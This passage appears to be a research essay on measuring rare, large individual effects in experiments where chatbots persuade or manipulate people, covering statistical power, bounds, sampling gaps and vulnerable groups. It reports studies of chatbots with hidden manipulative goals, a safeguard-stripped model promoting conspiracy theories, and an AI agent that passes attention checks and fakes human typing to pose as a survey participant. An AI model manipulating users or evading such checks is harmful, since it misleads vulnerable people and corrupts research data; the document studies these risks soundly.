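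These results are weak because each combination of assistant and type of decision had only about 39 people. If the share of harmful switches varied between people with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the manipulative assistants' effect would have to differ by nearly 40 points between people with high and low self-esteem for the study to detect the difference reliably. That is larger than the average effect. Sabour and colleagues also screened out people whose physical or mental health might have made them vulnerable to distress, which was sensible but may have removed some of the people most at risk.

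Google DeepMind ran a far larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and included 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Some participants talked with a Gemini model that had a hidden goal, while a control group read information cards. The results differed significantly between countries, so Akbulut and colleagues warn against generalising from one region to another. The differences may come from who joins online research platforms in each country as well as from national differences in persuadability.

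An average experiment in this series had about 1,100 people in three groups. If their answers varied as much as those in the UK political experiments, comparing one persuasion group with the controls could reliably detect a gap of at least about 8 points between the most trusting fifth and everyone else. Combining all nine experiments would lower that threshold to less than 3 points.

Participants rated their trust in AI and their AI literacy only after the conversation, which is a problem for that kind of comparison. Suppose everyone starts with the same level of trust, and those who find the chatbot convincing then rate their trust higher. Trusting people would appear to have been persuaded more, even though trust had no influence on persuasion. The trust ratings in the flood experiment have the same problem.

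### Results by trait

Most of the results in the table are exploratory or come from traits that researchers included mainly as statistical controls. Intervals are in brackets.

| Trait | Study | Sample | Direction | Size | Registered or exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Costello and colleagues | 2,594 | Higher trust, larger effect | 2.1 points per step on a 7-point scale (1.1 to 3.2) | Exploratory |
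| Trust in AI | Fan and colleagues | 274 | Unclear | Odds of persuasion multiplied by 1.12 per step on a 7-point scale (0.90 to 1.39) | Control variable in a registered study |
| Trust in AI | Sabour and colleagues | About half of 233 | Higher trust, more harmful financial choices | P = 0.09 | Secondary analysis |
| Knowledge: self-rated expertise | Jones and colleagues | Participants in the reasoning experiments | No sign of protection | P = 0.40 across subjects | Exploratory |
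| Knowledge: had heard counterarguments | Costello and colleagues | 539 | Unclear | −0.7 points per standard deviation (−3.5 to 2.1) | Exploratory |
| AI literacy, self-rated | Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Higher literacy, more reliance | About 9 percentage points per standard deviation | Control variable |
| AI literacy, self-rated | Fan and colleagues | 274 | Unclear | Standardised coefficient of −0.04 | Secondary analysis in a registered study |
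| AI literacy, self-rated | Xi and colleagues | 556 | More knowledge, larger change; more experience, smaller change | 2.8 and 3.6 points out of 100 per step | Stated hypothesis, tested within a subgroup |
| Thinking style: need for cognition | Jones and colleagues | Up to 671 students | Higher score, less persuasion | 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation | Exploratory |
| Thinking style: open-minded thinking | Costello and colleagues | 623 | Higher score, larger effect | 3.7 points per standard deviation (1.0 to 6.5) | Exploratory |
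| Age | Costello and colleagues | 539 | Unclear | −0.4 points per 14 years (−3.3 to 2.5) | Exploratory |

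## Looking for large individual changes without a known subgroup

None of these traits identifies a small group of people who change their minds dramatically. Such people may share no trait that a questionnaire measures. Researchers can still look for them by studying how much the change in answers varies from person to person, but they need a way to separate the chatbot's effect from the variation that survey answers ordinarily show.

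### Why a large change is not always a large effect

Suppose 10,000 people rate a policy from 0 to 100, wait ten minutes without talking to anyone, and rate it again. Both sets of answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the first answer explains 75% of the variance in the second. If the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation will be about 13 points, and about 1,200 people will move by 20 points or more in either direction. Nobody tried to persuade these people, but a histogram of the changes would seem to show a persuadable minority.

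Much of this is measurement error. People don't have an exact number in mind, so they put the slider in a slightly different place each time.

Measurement error also causes regression to the mean. An extreme first answer is usually extreme partly by chance, so the second tends to be closer to the average. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. In the example above, if the average answer is 60, people who first answer 10 will answer about 17 the second time. Anyone who treated before-and-after changes as effects would mistakenly attribute those 7 points to a chatbot.

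Careless answers cause the largest false changes. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an online experiment on political arguments written with AI, quality checks removed 27% of the completed submissions from the first session. Someone who places the slider at random both times has a 36% chance of appearing to change by 40 points or more. If 5% of participants do this, nearly 1% of the sample will appear to move at least 40 points towards the chatbot's position, and the same share will appear to move as far away from it.

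### Comparing large changes with a control group

Measurement error, regression to the mean and careless answers affect the control group too, so researchers can account for them by comparing how many people in each group show a large change.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported the two original debunking experiments. In the first, with 774 believers, the debunking chatbot lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did. Afterwards, 27.4% of the people who talked with the debunking chatbot rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

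The chatbot therefore moved at least 25.0% of these believers across the midpoint. It could have moved as many as 27.4%, if it somehow kept everyone who would have crossed without it above the midpoint. Sampling error adds about 4 percentage points of uncertainty to each bound.

But people can cross the midpoint without changing their belief much. If the chatbot had lowered everyone's belief by the same 16.8 points, everyone who started between 50 and 66 would have crossed, but someone who started at 100 would not. The result shows that the chatbot changed many people's minds about whether the theory was more likely true than false, but it is weak evidence that some people moved much further than others.

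*Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* makes the same objection to trials that count how many patients "responded" to a drug. A small benefit for everyone can push borderline patients past the threshold for a response. In the example with 10,000 people, if a chatbot moved everyone up by 3 points, the share who rise by 20 points or more would increase from 6.1% to 9.4%.

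A higher threshold reduces this problem. The same uniform shift would increase the share of people who rise by 40 points or more only from about 0.1% to 0.2%. If that share were a full percentage point higher in the treated group than in the control group, a uniform shift would be a poor explanation. But the comparison still can't show which treated people moved because of the chatbot.

Follow-up surveys can help distinguish real changes from response errors, because someone who misplaced the slider once is unlikely to repeat the mistake ten days later. When Costello and colleagues contacted participants again after ten days and two months, average belief in the debunking group had not changed significantly since the conversation. A momentary reaction is therefore an unlikely explanation for the average effect. To learn about the largest individual changes, researchers would need to check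 whether the people who moved furthest also stayed where they were.

### Testing whether the chatbot spreads answers out

Another approach uses everyone's answers instead of counting those past a threshold. If a chatbot moves everyone by the same amount, the treated answers shift but stay equally spread out. If it moves some people much further than others, and the size of the effect is unrelated to what people would have answered anyway, the treated answers spread out more:

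variance with the chatbot = variance without it + variance of the individual effects

Suppose the average effect is 3 points and 1% of people move 60 points. Everyone else must then move about 2.4 points, so the two groups' effects differ by 57.6 points. The variance of the individual effects is:

0.01 × 0.99 × 57.6² ≈ 33

Without the chatbot, the standard deviation is 25, so the variance is 625. The tail raises the variance to 658 and the standard deviation to only 25.65.

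Detecting an increase in the standard deviation from 25 to 25.65 with 80% power takes about 12,000 people per arm. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* (Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan, 2020) gives the standard error for the logarithm of the ratio between two standard deviations, which is about 1/√n with n people in each arm. The logarithm of 25.65/25 is 0.0256, and this must be 2.8 standard errors to reach 80% power.

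The pretest makes the tail much easier to detect. If it explains 75% of the variance, the unexplained variance falls from 625 to 156, but the tail still adds 33. This raises the standard deviation from 12.5 to 13.75, an increase that a study with about 860 people per arm can detect.

| Share who move 60 points | People per arm without the pretest | People per arm with the pretest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 540 | 60 |
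| 1% | 12,000 | 860 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 million | 74,000 |

A pretest this good reduces the sample needed to detect an average effect to a quarter of its size. Here it reduces the sample needed to detect each of the two rarer tails even more, to about a fourteenth or less. Even with the pretest, finding a tail of one person in a thousand would take 148,000 people in total, nearly twice the published total for the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

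#### When answers do not follow a bell curve

These figures assume that answers are normally distributed. *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests* explains that the simplest test, which divides one variance by the other, relies on the same assumption.

Real changes in opinion often have heavier tails (more extreme values) than a normal distribution. Many people give exactly the same answer twice, while a few jump across the scale. The variance estimate is then less precise because it depends heavily on how many of those few happen to be in each arm.

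The large changes researchers are looking for cause this problem themselves. If 1% of people move 60 points, the treated answers are no longer normally distributed, and the required sample rises from 860 people per arm to about 1,500. If ordinary answers also have heavy tails, with a kurtosis (the usual measure of how heavy the tails are) of 6 instead of the normal 3, it rises to about 2,600. The sample of 60 people in the first row of the table is especially optimistic, because it would include only about three people who moved far.

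*Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects* (Mills, Higgins and colleagues, 2021) recommends Levene's test for data that are not normally distributed. The test compares how far answers lie from the centre of their group without squaring the distances, so extreme answers have less influence. This helps with non-normal data, but it can make a rare tail harder to detect because the extreme answers contain most of the information about it.

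A wider spread can have other causes. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* lists selective dropout and problems with the measurement scale, and calls extra variance "screening evidence" rather than proof. In persuasion experiments, differences between models and issues can also widen the spread of answers in the treatment group, even if everyone is equally persuadable.

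### How a tail can leave the spread unchanged

The variance test can also miss a tail completely. The formula above leaves out a term that matters when effects are related to what people would otherwise have answered:

variance with the chatbot = variance without it + variance of effects + 2 × covariance of effects and untreated answers

The covariance is negative when the people who move furthest towards 100 are those who would otherwise have given low answers. This is hard to avoid when the effects are large, because the scale ends at 100.

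Suppose that without the chatbot, the 1% who move 60 points would have averaged 30 and everyone else would have averaged 59. With the chatbot, the 1% average 90 and everyone else averages about 61. The big movers go from 29 points below the others to 29 points above them, so the overall spread barely changes. If they had started lower, the chatbot would have reduced the spread.

Mills and colleagues found this pattern in a trial of online therapy for depression. After four months, depression scores had a standard deviation of 11.2 in the therapy group and 13.5 in the control group. The narrower spread probably reflected real differences in how much patients benefited, because the original trial had found that therapy helped people with severe depression more than people with mild depression. Adjusting for initial severity reduced the gap in variance by nearly two thirds.

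Persuasion can narrow the spread in the same way. If everyone moved a fifth of the way towards the same position, the standard deviation would fall by 20%, enough to hide the increase of under 3% from a tail of one person in a hundred.

Comparing people with similar pretests removes much of this problem. Among people who start near 30, the few who finish at 90 stand out. The analysis must let the average effect vary with the pretest, because otherwise a ceiling effect can look like a difference in spread. The comparison can still miss a few people with large effects if, without treatment, they would have given unusually low second answers for their pretest.

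Equal spreads are therefore only limited evidence that everyone responds alike. Munkholm and colleagues analyzed 222 trials that compared antidepressants with placebos in 61,144 patients. For changes in depression scores, the ratio of the standard deviations was 1.00 (interval 0.99 to 1.02). They concluded that it may be most reasonable to assume the average effect applies to each patient.

That is a sensible default, but the data allow for considerable variation. Their simulation used a depression scale on which scores had a standard deviation of 8 points and drugs beat placebos by 2 points. On that scale, a ratio of 1.02 is compatible with 1% of patients improving by about 16 points more than everyone else, even if effects are unrelated to how patients would have done on a placebo.

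### Similar averages, different tails

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that AI persuasion can have similar average effects but different tails. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. Only people who initially rated their belief between 25 and 75 could take part.

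The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. On average, belief fell by 12.1 points after the debunking conversations and rose by 13.6 after those promoting the theory. The difference in size between these two changes could easily be due to chance. But belief fell by at least 40 points for 16% of the debunking group, while it rose by at least that much for 7% of the group whose chatbot promoted the theory (P < 0.001).

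People who moved at least 40 points account for more than half of the average change in the debunking group. If they were 16% of the group, they contributed at least 6.4 of the 12.1 points, so everyone else moved by less than 7 points on average. In the other group, the 93% who moved less than 40 points could have moved by nearly 12 points on average.

The confidence intervals suggest that the changes had a standard deviation of about 24 points after debunking and 17 after promotion. Random assignment should give both groups similar amounts of measurement error and carelessness, and an effect that is the same for everyone would not widen the spread. The effects of at least one of the chatbots must therefore have varied between people.

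Some of this variation may have come from the theories rather than the people. The final beliefs of people assigned to the two chatbots differed by 38.7 points for theories that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, but by only 18.3 for theories about a cover-up at Area 51.

The scale also gave people more room to fall than to rise. Starting beliefs averaged 55, with a standard deviation of about 11. If they roughly followed a bell curve, about nine in ten people could have fallen by 40 points, but only two thirds could have risen by 40. Among people with enough room, the shares who moved that far would be about 18% for falls and 10% for rises. The scale therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

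A bigger weakness is that the experiments had no control group without persuasion. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier control groups had shown almost no change in belief, but that was only true on average. People who are unsure about a theory may also give less stable answers than committed believers. Some of the 16% and 7% would probably have moved 40 points anyway, and we can't tell how many without a control group.

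The researchers noticed the difference in large changes only after looking at the data, but found it again in the fourth experiment, which used four newer models. That comparison is harder to interpret because one of the four, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the conspiracy theory even when told to promote it.

Costello and colleagues also used a causal forest to predict which participants would move furthest. In the quarter with the largest predicted effects, the gap between the two chatbots' effects was 39.1 points, or about 20 in each direction if they were equally persuasive. In the quarter with the smallest predicted effects, it was 17.5 points. Trust in AI was again among the strongest predictors, while people who used AI often were harder to persuade. Being in the most persuadable quarter is still a poor predictor of moving 40 points, because that group's average change was only about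 half that.

### What no sample size can show

A larger experiment would estimate the spread of answers in each arm more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the two sets of answers pair up, because researchers see only one answer from each pair. No matter how many people take part, random assignment does not identify the full set of pairs, which statisticians call the joint distribution.

*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) shows how much this can matter in a case where outcomes are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. The table applies its formula to an average effect of 3 points and a standard deviation of 25, ignoring the scale's upper and lower limits. An experiment would produce exactly the same data whichever row was true.

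| Correlation between a person's two answers | Standard deviation of individual effects | Average effect in the most affected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 points | 3 points |
| 0.9 | 11 points | 23 points |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 47 points |
| 0 | 35 points | 65 points |

If the two answers are perfectly correlated, everyone moves 3 points. If the correlation is lower, some people move much further towards the chatbot's position and others move away from it.

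If the pretest explains 75% of the variance in both arms in the same way, the correlation can't be below 0.5, which excludes the last row. The first row is unlikely in practice, because people place the slider slightly differently each time even when their opinion hasn't changed.

#### Bounds on how many people moved

The data can't give the exact number of people with large effects, but they do limit it. For continuous outcomes, statisticians call these limits Makarov bounds. Suppose answers are normally distributed, with an average of 50 in the control group and 53 in the treated group, and a standard deviation of 25 in both. Someone who moves up by at least 60 points must have an untreated answer below 21.5 or a treated answer of at least 81.5, because otherwise the two answers would be less than 60 points apart. About 12.7% of control answers are below 21.5 and about 12.7% of treated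 answers are above 81.5, so at most about 25.4% of people could have moved that far.

The share who moved 60 points or more therefore can't exceed about 25%. It could also be zero, since a uniform shift of 3 points would produce the same data. If a pretest explains 75% of the variance, researchers can apply the same reasoning among people with similar starting views, which lowers the upper limit to about 2.3%. In this example, an ordinary pretest can rule out a large group of people who moved that far, but not one or two people in a hundred.

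Yes-or-no outcomes have simpler limits, called Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. The earlier range of 25.0% to 27.4% for believers who crossed the midpoint is an example. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) uses these bounds to limit how many people a change could harm. In its example, the click rate is 50% for both the old and new versions of a website. The new version might affect nobody, or it might make half the users click and stop the other half from clicking.

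Knowing more about people narrows the range. Suppose half the users are keen and 90% of them click on either version, while only 10% of the others do. The new version could stop at most 10% of each group from clicking, so the upper limit on the share of users it stops falls from 50% to 10%. Kallus proves that the exact share can be known only in special cases, such as when everyone with the same measured traits has the same outcome in one of the arms. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) derives tighter limits for the same problem.

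Subgroup predictions can give only a minimum for the largest individual effects. Kallus proves that the average effect among the most harmed tenth of people is at least as bad as the average among the tenth whose traits predict the worst effects. Likewise, the tenth of people who move furthest move at least as far, on average, as the tenth predicted to move furthest. In the debunking experiments with believers, the causal forest predicted reductions in belief of between 6.6 and 20.5 points. If those predictions are accurate, some people moved at least 20.5 points, but the predictions don't show how far the most affected people moved.

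### Several conversations with the same person

Even if researchers knew how much one conversation changed each person's views, they wouldn't know whether the people who changed a lot would do so again. Munkholm and colleagues explain that a drug trial can answer the equivalent question only if each patient receives both the drug and the placebo more than once. A patient who does better on the drug each time probably responds to it, but one who does better only once may have happened to feel better that week.

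A successful argument may have lasting effects, which makes it hard to repeat the same persuasion test on the same person. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* notes that switching people between treatments may not work if the first has lasting effects. Researchers could instead use a different issue each time, and randomly choose which issues each person discusses in a persuasive conversation and which in a neutral one.

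The neutral conversations would help identify people whose answers are always erratic. Observing the same people repeatedly can also make the limits on individual effects much tighter under plausible assumptions (*Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data*, 2020).

The table shows how quickly repetition could separate the two groups. In this hypothetical example, 100 of 10,000 people move 60 points in any persuasive conversation, 500 answer at random, and the rest move about 2.4 points.

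| Conversations, all followed by a rise of 40 points or more | Stable big movers | People answering at random | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94 | 90 | 17 |
| Two | 88 | 16 | 0 |
| Three | 83 | 3 | 0 |

Fewer than half of the people with a large rise after one conversation are really susceptible, compared with nearly all of those with a large rise after three. The example assumes that everyone has room for a large rise, so the chatbot would have to argue each time for a position the person initially opposed. This approach would also miss people who are highly persuadable only on certain subjects, such as their health or money.

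Several conversations with the same person can measure stable susceptibility only if earlier ones don't change how the person responds to later ones. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues gave participants feedback after each of their five conversations. An adviser that was always right persuaded 80% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For an adviser that was always wrong, the figure fell from 56% to 35%. The fifth conversation used a question that participants had been much less sure about, so it isn't comparable with the first four. A test of stable susceptibility would need to randomise the order of the issues and withhold feedback until the end.

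The conspiracy experiments with uncertain participants already include a second conversation. Everyone whose chatbot had promoted a theory then talked with another chatbot that corrected the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In the second, one participant's belief in a theory about chemtrails began at 49, rose to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the correction.

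Someone who swings this far in both directions may be unusually easy to persuade, but comparing the two changes across participants would be misleading. Both changes are calculated from the rating between the conversations, so a person who placed the slider too high then would seem to rise and fall more than they did. Researchers could fix this by asking for a second rating before the correction began, and using one rating to measure the rise and the other to measure the fall.

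## Who is missing from online samples

Repeated conversations can identify susceptible people only if those people take part. Most large persuasion experiments recruit through paid online panels, where people must pass several filters before their answers count. If the filters remove most of the highly susceptible people, even a very large sample will include few or none of them.

### From the population to the final sample

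An 84-year-old woman who lives alone and has early dementia would need internet access, a Prolific account and fluent English to take part in the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. She would also have to notice one of the studies while it was open and decide to join.

She would then have to understand a consent form and pass the writing test, which asked what one thing she would change about the world and why. GPT-4 graded each answer as coherent or incoherent, and anyone who failed could not take part. The grading instructions gave "i love dogs and cats" as an example of a fail and a wish to eradicate malaria as an example of a pass. A wish for everyone to be poorer also passed, because answers were graded only on coherence.

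She would then see an attention check, a paragraph about news sources with an instruction to ignore the question and select "Television or print news only". Hackenburg and colleagues mention people who failed the writing test among those who could not take part, but they don't mention people who failed this check. Finally, she would have to explain her view of a policy in writing, exchange typed messages with a chatbot for about nine minutes and answer the policy questions again.

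The writing test helps remove careless participants, whose random answers can look like large effects. But it can't distinguish someone who isn't trying from someone who is trying but can't do it.

The middle column of the table is inferred from how each filter works.

| Group | Filters most likely to remove them | What the UK experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| People who know little about politics | Choosing to join, if surveys don't interest them | Education and two quiz questions about Parliament |
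| Isolated people | Internet access, for those who are also offline | Nothing about isolation |
| Very old people | Internet access and joining a panel | Age |
| People with cognitive impairment | Consent, the writing test and the typed conversation | Nothing about cognition |
| Acutely unwell people | Joining or finishing a study while ill | Nothing about health |

People who know little about politics are probably the least likely to be missing, since the writing test requires no political knowledge. Isolated people could be more common on panels than in the population, because members do the work alone and at home. The UK data can't show whether they are, because it includes no question about loneliness.

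Online samples include so few very old people that mistyped ages can outnumber them. A few participants in the first UK study gave ages above 100, which Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to typing mistakes. The very old people who do take part are also likely to be healthier than others their age, because the filters for taking part would often exclude people with dementia.

Acute illness is temporary, so someone with bipolar disorder might complete surveys for ten months of the year and stop during a manic episode. He would still be a panel member, but no experiment would observe him when he might be easiest to persuade. A person whose thoughts are disorganised would probably fail the writing test, while someone who could describe a delusion clearly might pass.

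Leaving out people without internet access hardly affects an estimate of the harm online chatbots do to their users, because these people can't use them. But AI phone calls, like those in the experiment on male and female voices, could still reach them.

### People who leave during the experiment

In the UK experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people left after being assigned to a condition but before giving a final answer. These figures don't include people who failed the writing test, which came before assignment.

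Dropout differed between conditions. In the first study, 10.6% of the people assigned to the smallest model dropped out, compared with 3.1% of the control group. In the second, 4.9% of those assigned to GPT-4.5 dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. If a persuasive conversation upsets some people and they close the window, those who remain are no longer quite comparable with the control group.

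Hackenburg and colleagues checked this by replacing each missing final answer with the person's pretest answer. Their main results barely changed. For GPT-4.5 in the second study, for example, the effect fell from 11.4 to 11.0 points.

This is a useful check on the average, but it assumes that nobody who left had changed their mind. If the missing 4.9% would all have moved 60 points, GPT-4.5's effect would have been about 13.8 points. Across the three studies, people left about 3,000 times. A tail of one person in a thousand would be only about 100 responses, so the dropouts could in principle include all of it. There is no sign that they do, and many people may have left because they were bored or lost their connection.

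### What happens when 2% of people are missing

Suppose a chatbot moves the people in a sample by an average of 3 points. The filters exclude 2% of the population, and the chatbot would move these people ten times as far, by 30 points. The average for the whole population is then:

0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 30 = 3.54 points

The experiment's estimate is too low by about half a point. That is less than the margin of error in an experiment with 2,000 people, where answers vary by 12.5 points around what the pretest predicts. But if a million people used the chatbot, 20,000 of them would move by an average of 30 points, and the experiment's results would not show it.

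If the filters remove the whole group, researchers learn no more about it from 77,000 participants than from 2,000. A random sample of 2,000 people from the whole population would include about 40 members of the group, enough to detect a difference of about 11 points or more. The true gap is 27 points, so researchers would probably find it, as long as they had measured the relevant trait.

### Why weighting cannot replace missing people

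Researchers often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to people from groups it underrepresents:

weight = share of the population ÷ share of the sample

If people over 65 make up 20% of the population but 5% of the sample, weighting counts each of them four times. Weighting can't produce an estimate for a group with no members in the sample, because there are no answers to multiply.

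A group with very few members in the sample is almost as difficult to handle as one that is missing. Suppose only one person in a sample of 2,000 belongs to a group that makes up 2% of the population. Her weight would be 40, so if she misplaced one slider, the result could change noticeably. Her answer alone also couldn't show the chatbot's effect on her group, because that requires group members in both the treatment and control arms.

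The gap is easy to miss because researchers weight their samples by broad traits. Hackenburg and colleagues used age, sex and education, and their sample included older people, so they could calculate the weights. But a healthy 84-year-old then stands in for people of the same age who have dementia. The method assumes that, among people of the same age, sex and education, those who took part respond to a chatbot in the same way as those who didn't. The researchers can't test this assumption with the experiment's data, which cover only people who took part.

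Reweighting barely changed the UK results, but for this reason it can't show how people who could never have passed the filters would respond.

### How well online samples match national ones

There is good evidence that these worries matter less for most adults than one might expect. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, examined 27 survey experiments that researchers had run twice, first with nationally representative samples of Americans and then on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks.

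Most of the national samples came from a panel that recruited people through random telephone numbers or addresses and gave internet access to those who lacked it, so people didn't need to be online already or to look for paid surveys. If those two requirements greatly changed how a typical sample responds, the two versions of each experiment should have produced different results.

Coppock and colleagues divided participants into 16 overlapping groups by age, education, gender, race, party and ideology, then compared each group's average effect in the national sample with its average effect on Mechanical Turk. The estimates differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20 such differences, so some of them were probably real. But none of the comparisons showed a group moving significantly in opposite directions in the two samples.

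This agreement could arise because people respond in much the same way, or because they respond differently for reasons unrelated to whether they join Mechanical Turk. If stable differences between groups were common, a group with an unusually large effect in the national version of an experiment should also have had one in the repeat. Coppock and colleagues mostly did not find this pattern. Most groups' effects were close to the overall average, so they concluded that people in these experiments responded in broadly similar ways.

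A 2026 list of *Errata* corrects how the paper describes its sample sizes. The headline figure of 101,745 survey responses included people the researchers had not assigned to the experiment in question, and the analyses used 69,599 observations. The estimates and conclusions did not change.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite similar comparisons to defend their own sample. They argue that even if the absolute size of an effect doesn't carry over to the general population, the relative sizes of different effects should. This is a reasonable defence of their conclusions about which models and methods persuade people most, but it is less helpful for estimating how many people a chatbot would affect severely.

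#### Why rare groups are different

The oldest group in the comparison was everyone aged 60 or over, so it put a 62-year-old teacher with a 90-year-old in a care home. The experiments averaged about 1,300 observations each, so a group that made up 2% of the sample would have had only about 26. Both samples also lacked people who couldn't or wouldn't complete a survey, so comparing the samples can't show how those people would respond.

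Coppock and colleagues accept that larger samples would reveal more differences between groups. They argue that if researchers need such large samples to find the differences, the differences can't be large. This is a good argument about men and women, or about graduates and non-graduates, but it fails for rare groups, which a study can easily miss even if they respond very differently from everyone else.

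The experiments also tested standard survey materials rather than long conversations with a chatbot that could adapt to each reply. Coppock and colleagues stress that they changed only who took part and kept the treatments, outcomes and setting the same.

### When the participant is an AI

A newer problem is that some participants may not be people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. The agent gives each simulated participant traits such as age, education and income, and records earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitates human mouse movements and typing, including typos.

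The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also adjusted its answers to the education level it had been given, naming 30% of US state capitals correctly as a person who had not finished high school and 95.5% as a person with a postgraduate degree. Some participants who appear to be poorly educated or very old could therefore be software run by someone who wants the participation fee.

Such agents could also create a false tail. In a repeat of a well-known political science experiment, Westwood found that the agent correctly identified the study's purpose in 85% of trials in one condition and 96% in the other. An agent that recognised a persuasion experiment might report a large change after a persuasive conversation and none after a neutral one. If 1% of participants were agents that reported a 60-point change, the results would look as if one person in a hundred had been strongly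 persuaded. Repeating the experiment with the same participants wouldn't expose the agents, because they could respond the same way every time.

Researchers disagree about how common this is. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a panel that monitors its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also distinguish autonomous agents from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

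The available figures on prevalence support them. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably written by AI, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from a 13th company. Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool, although an outside researcher told Retraction Watch that the work was rigorous.

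In an open letter, Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, describes what appears to be the same study and names Mechanical Turk as the exception. The experiments that Coppock and colleagues compared predate modern chatbots, so their findings may not apply to Mechanical Turk today.

A rate just below 1% hardly affects an average. But it could be as large as the share of extreme responses that researchers are looking for, so a study of those responses needs stricter checks than a study of averages.

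People who use chatbots to write their answers are probably a more common problem. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample reported using AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying doesn't prove AI use, but it weakens any writing test because someone who can't write a coherent answer can paste one in. A model that grades only coherence will probably pass it.

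Fraud by people can cause similar problems. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes people abroad who speak little English and complete surveys for money. Their answers can look like a bot's. The abstract of *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* also suggests that differences in quality among human participants may be a greater threat than AI agents.

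### Why researchers exclude the people most at risk

Researchers deliberately leave some people out of their samples. An ethics committee has to consider whether participants can understand what they are agreeing to and whether the study could harm them. Three bodies reviewed the UK experiments: an ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute, a research board at the UK AI Security Institute and a committee at MIT.

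The researchers instructed the models not to tell participants that the aim was to persuade them. Afterwards, they explained this aim in a written debrief and encouraged people to think about whether and why their views had changed. Participants could also withdraw their answers.

These are reasonable safeguards for a nine-minute conversation about public policy, but they depend on participants understanding and remembering the debrief. A person with dementia might forget it and keep the new belief. A person with paranoid delusions might take the admission that a chatbot had secretly tried to influence them as proof that their suspicions were right.

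The law can be stricter still. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 restricts research on people who can't consent. The research must concern the condition that affects them or its treatment, and researchers must have good reason to think that people who can consent couldn't provide comparable evidence. If participants don't stand to benefit, the risk to them must be negligible. An experiment testing whether people with dementia can be talked into a bad investment would be very unlikely to qualify, even with imaginary money.

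Experiments on manipulation are less likely to include people who are more likely to be harmed by it. Sabour and colleagues, for example, excluded some people through health screening. A small average effect in such a study can't show that the exclusion was unnecessary.

Researchers have more freedom when the persuasion is meant to help. An ethics committee might approve a trial in which a chatbot encourages people with early dementia to check a suspicious phone call with a relative. If the participants changed their minds much more than other people did, that would be a warning sign that they may also be more vulnerable to harmful persuasion, although they might respond differently to a chatbot that was trying to deceive them. Some researchers have recruited at-risk people, but much of the evidence about harmful persuasion has to come from people whom a scammer or chatbot has already affected.

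## Isolated and attached users in studies lasting weeks

Lonely people can join online studies as easily as anyone else, so researchers can recruit them far more easily than people with dementia or delusions. The worry is that isolated people talk with the same chatbot week after week, become attached to it and have nobody else to ask whether it is right. But the standard experiment is one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. That leaves no time to become attached or to ask someone else, so it is a poor test of whether isolation makes people easier to persuade.

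Isolation also differs from loneliness. An isolated person has few contacts, while a lonely person feels short of company, even in a crowded house. Loneliness seems more relevant to attachment, and isolation to whether a user has anyone to point out a chatbot's mistakes. In the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who received no feedback followed a consistently wrong adviser about as often as a consistently right one.

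Persuasion might also last longer in people who have nobody to check with. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after their first experiment and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Suppose a chatbot returns to the same issue once a week, and each conversation moves everyone by 2 points. Suppose also that a month after each conversation, a person with many friends keeps 40% of the shift, while an isolated person keeps 70% because nobody argues back.

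| Total shift | Person with many friends | Isolated person |
|---|---|---|
| After one conversation | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| After eight weekly conversations | 8.2 points | 12.0 points |
| A month after the last conversation | 3.3 points | 8.4 points |

An experiment with one conversation and one survey would show no difference between these two people. The 70% figure is invented, though. The example also assumes that the eighth conversation works as well as the first, which is unlikely once the chatbot has used its best arguments.

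### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

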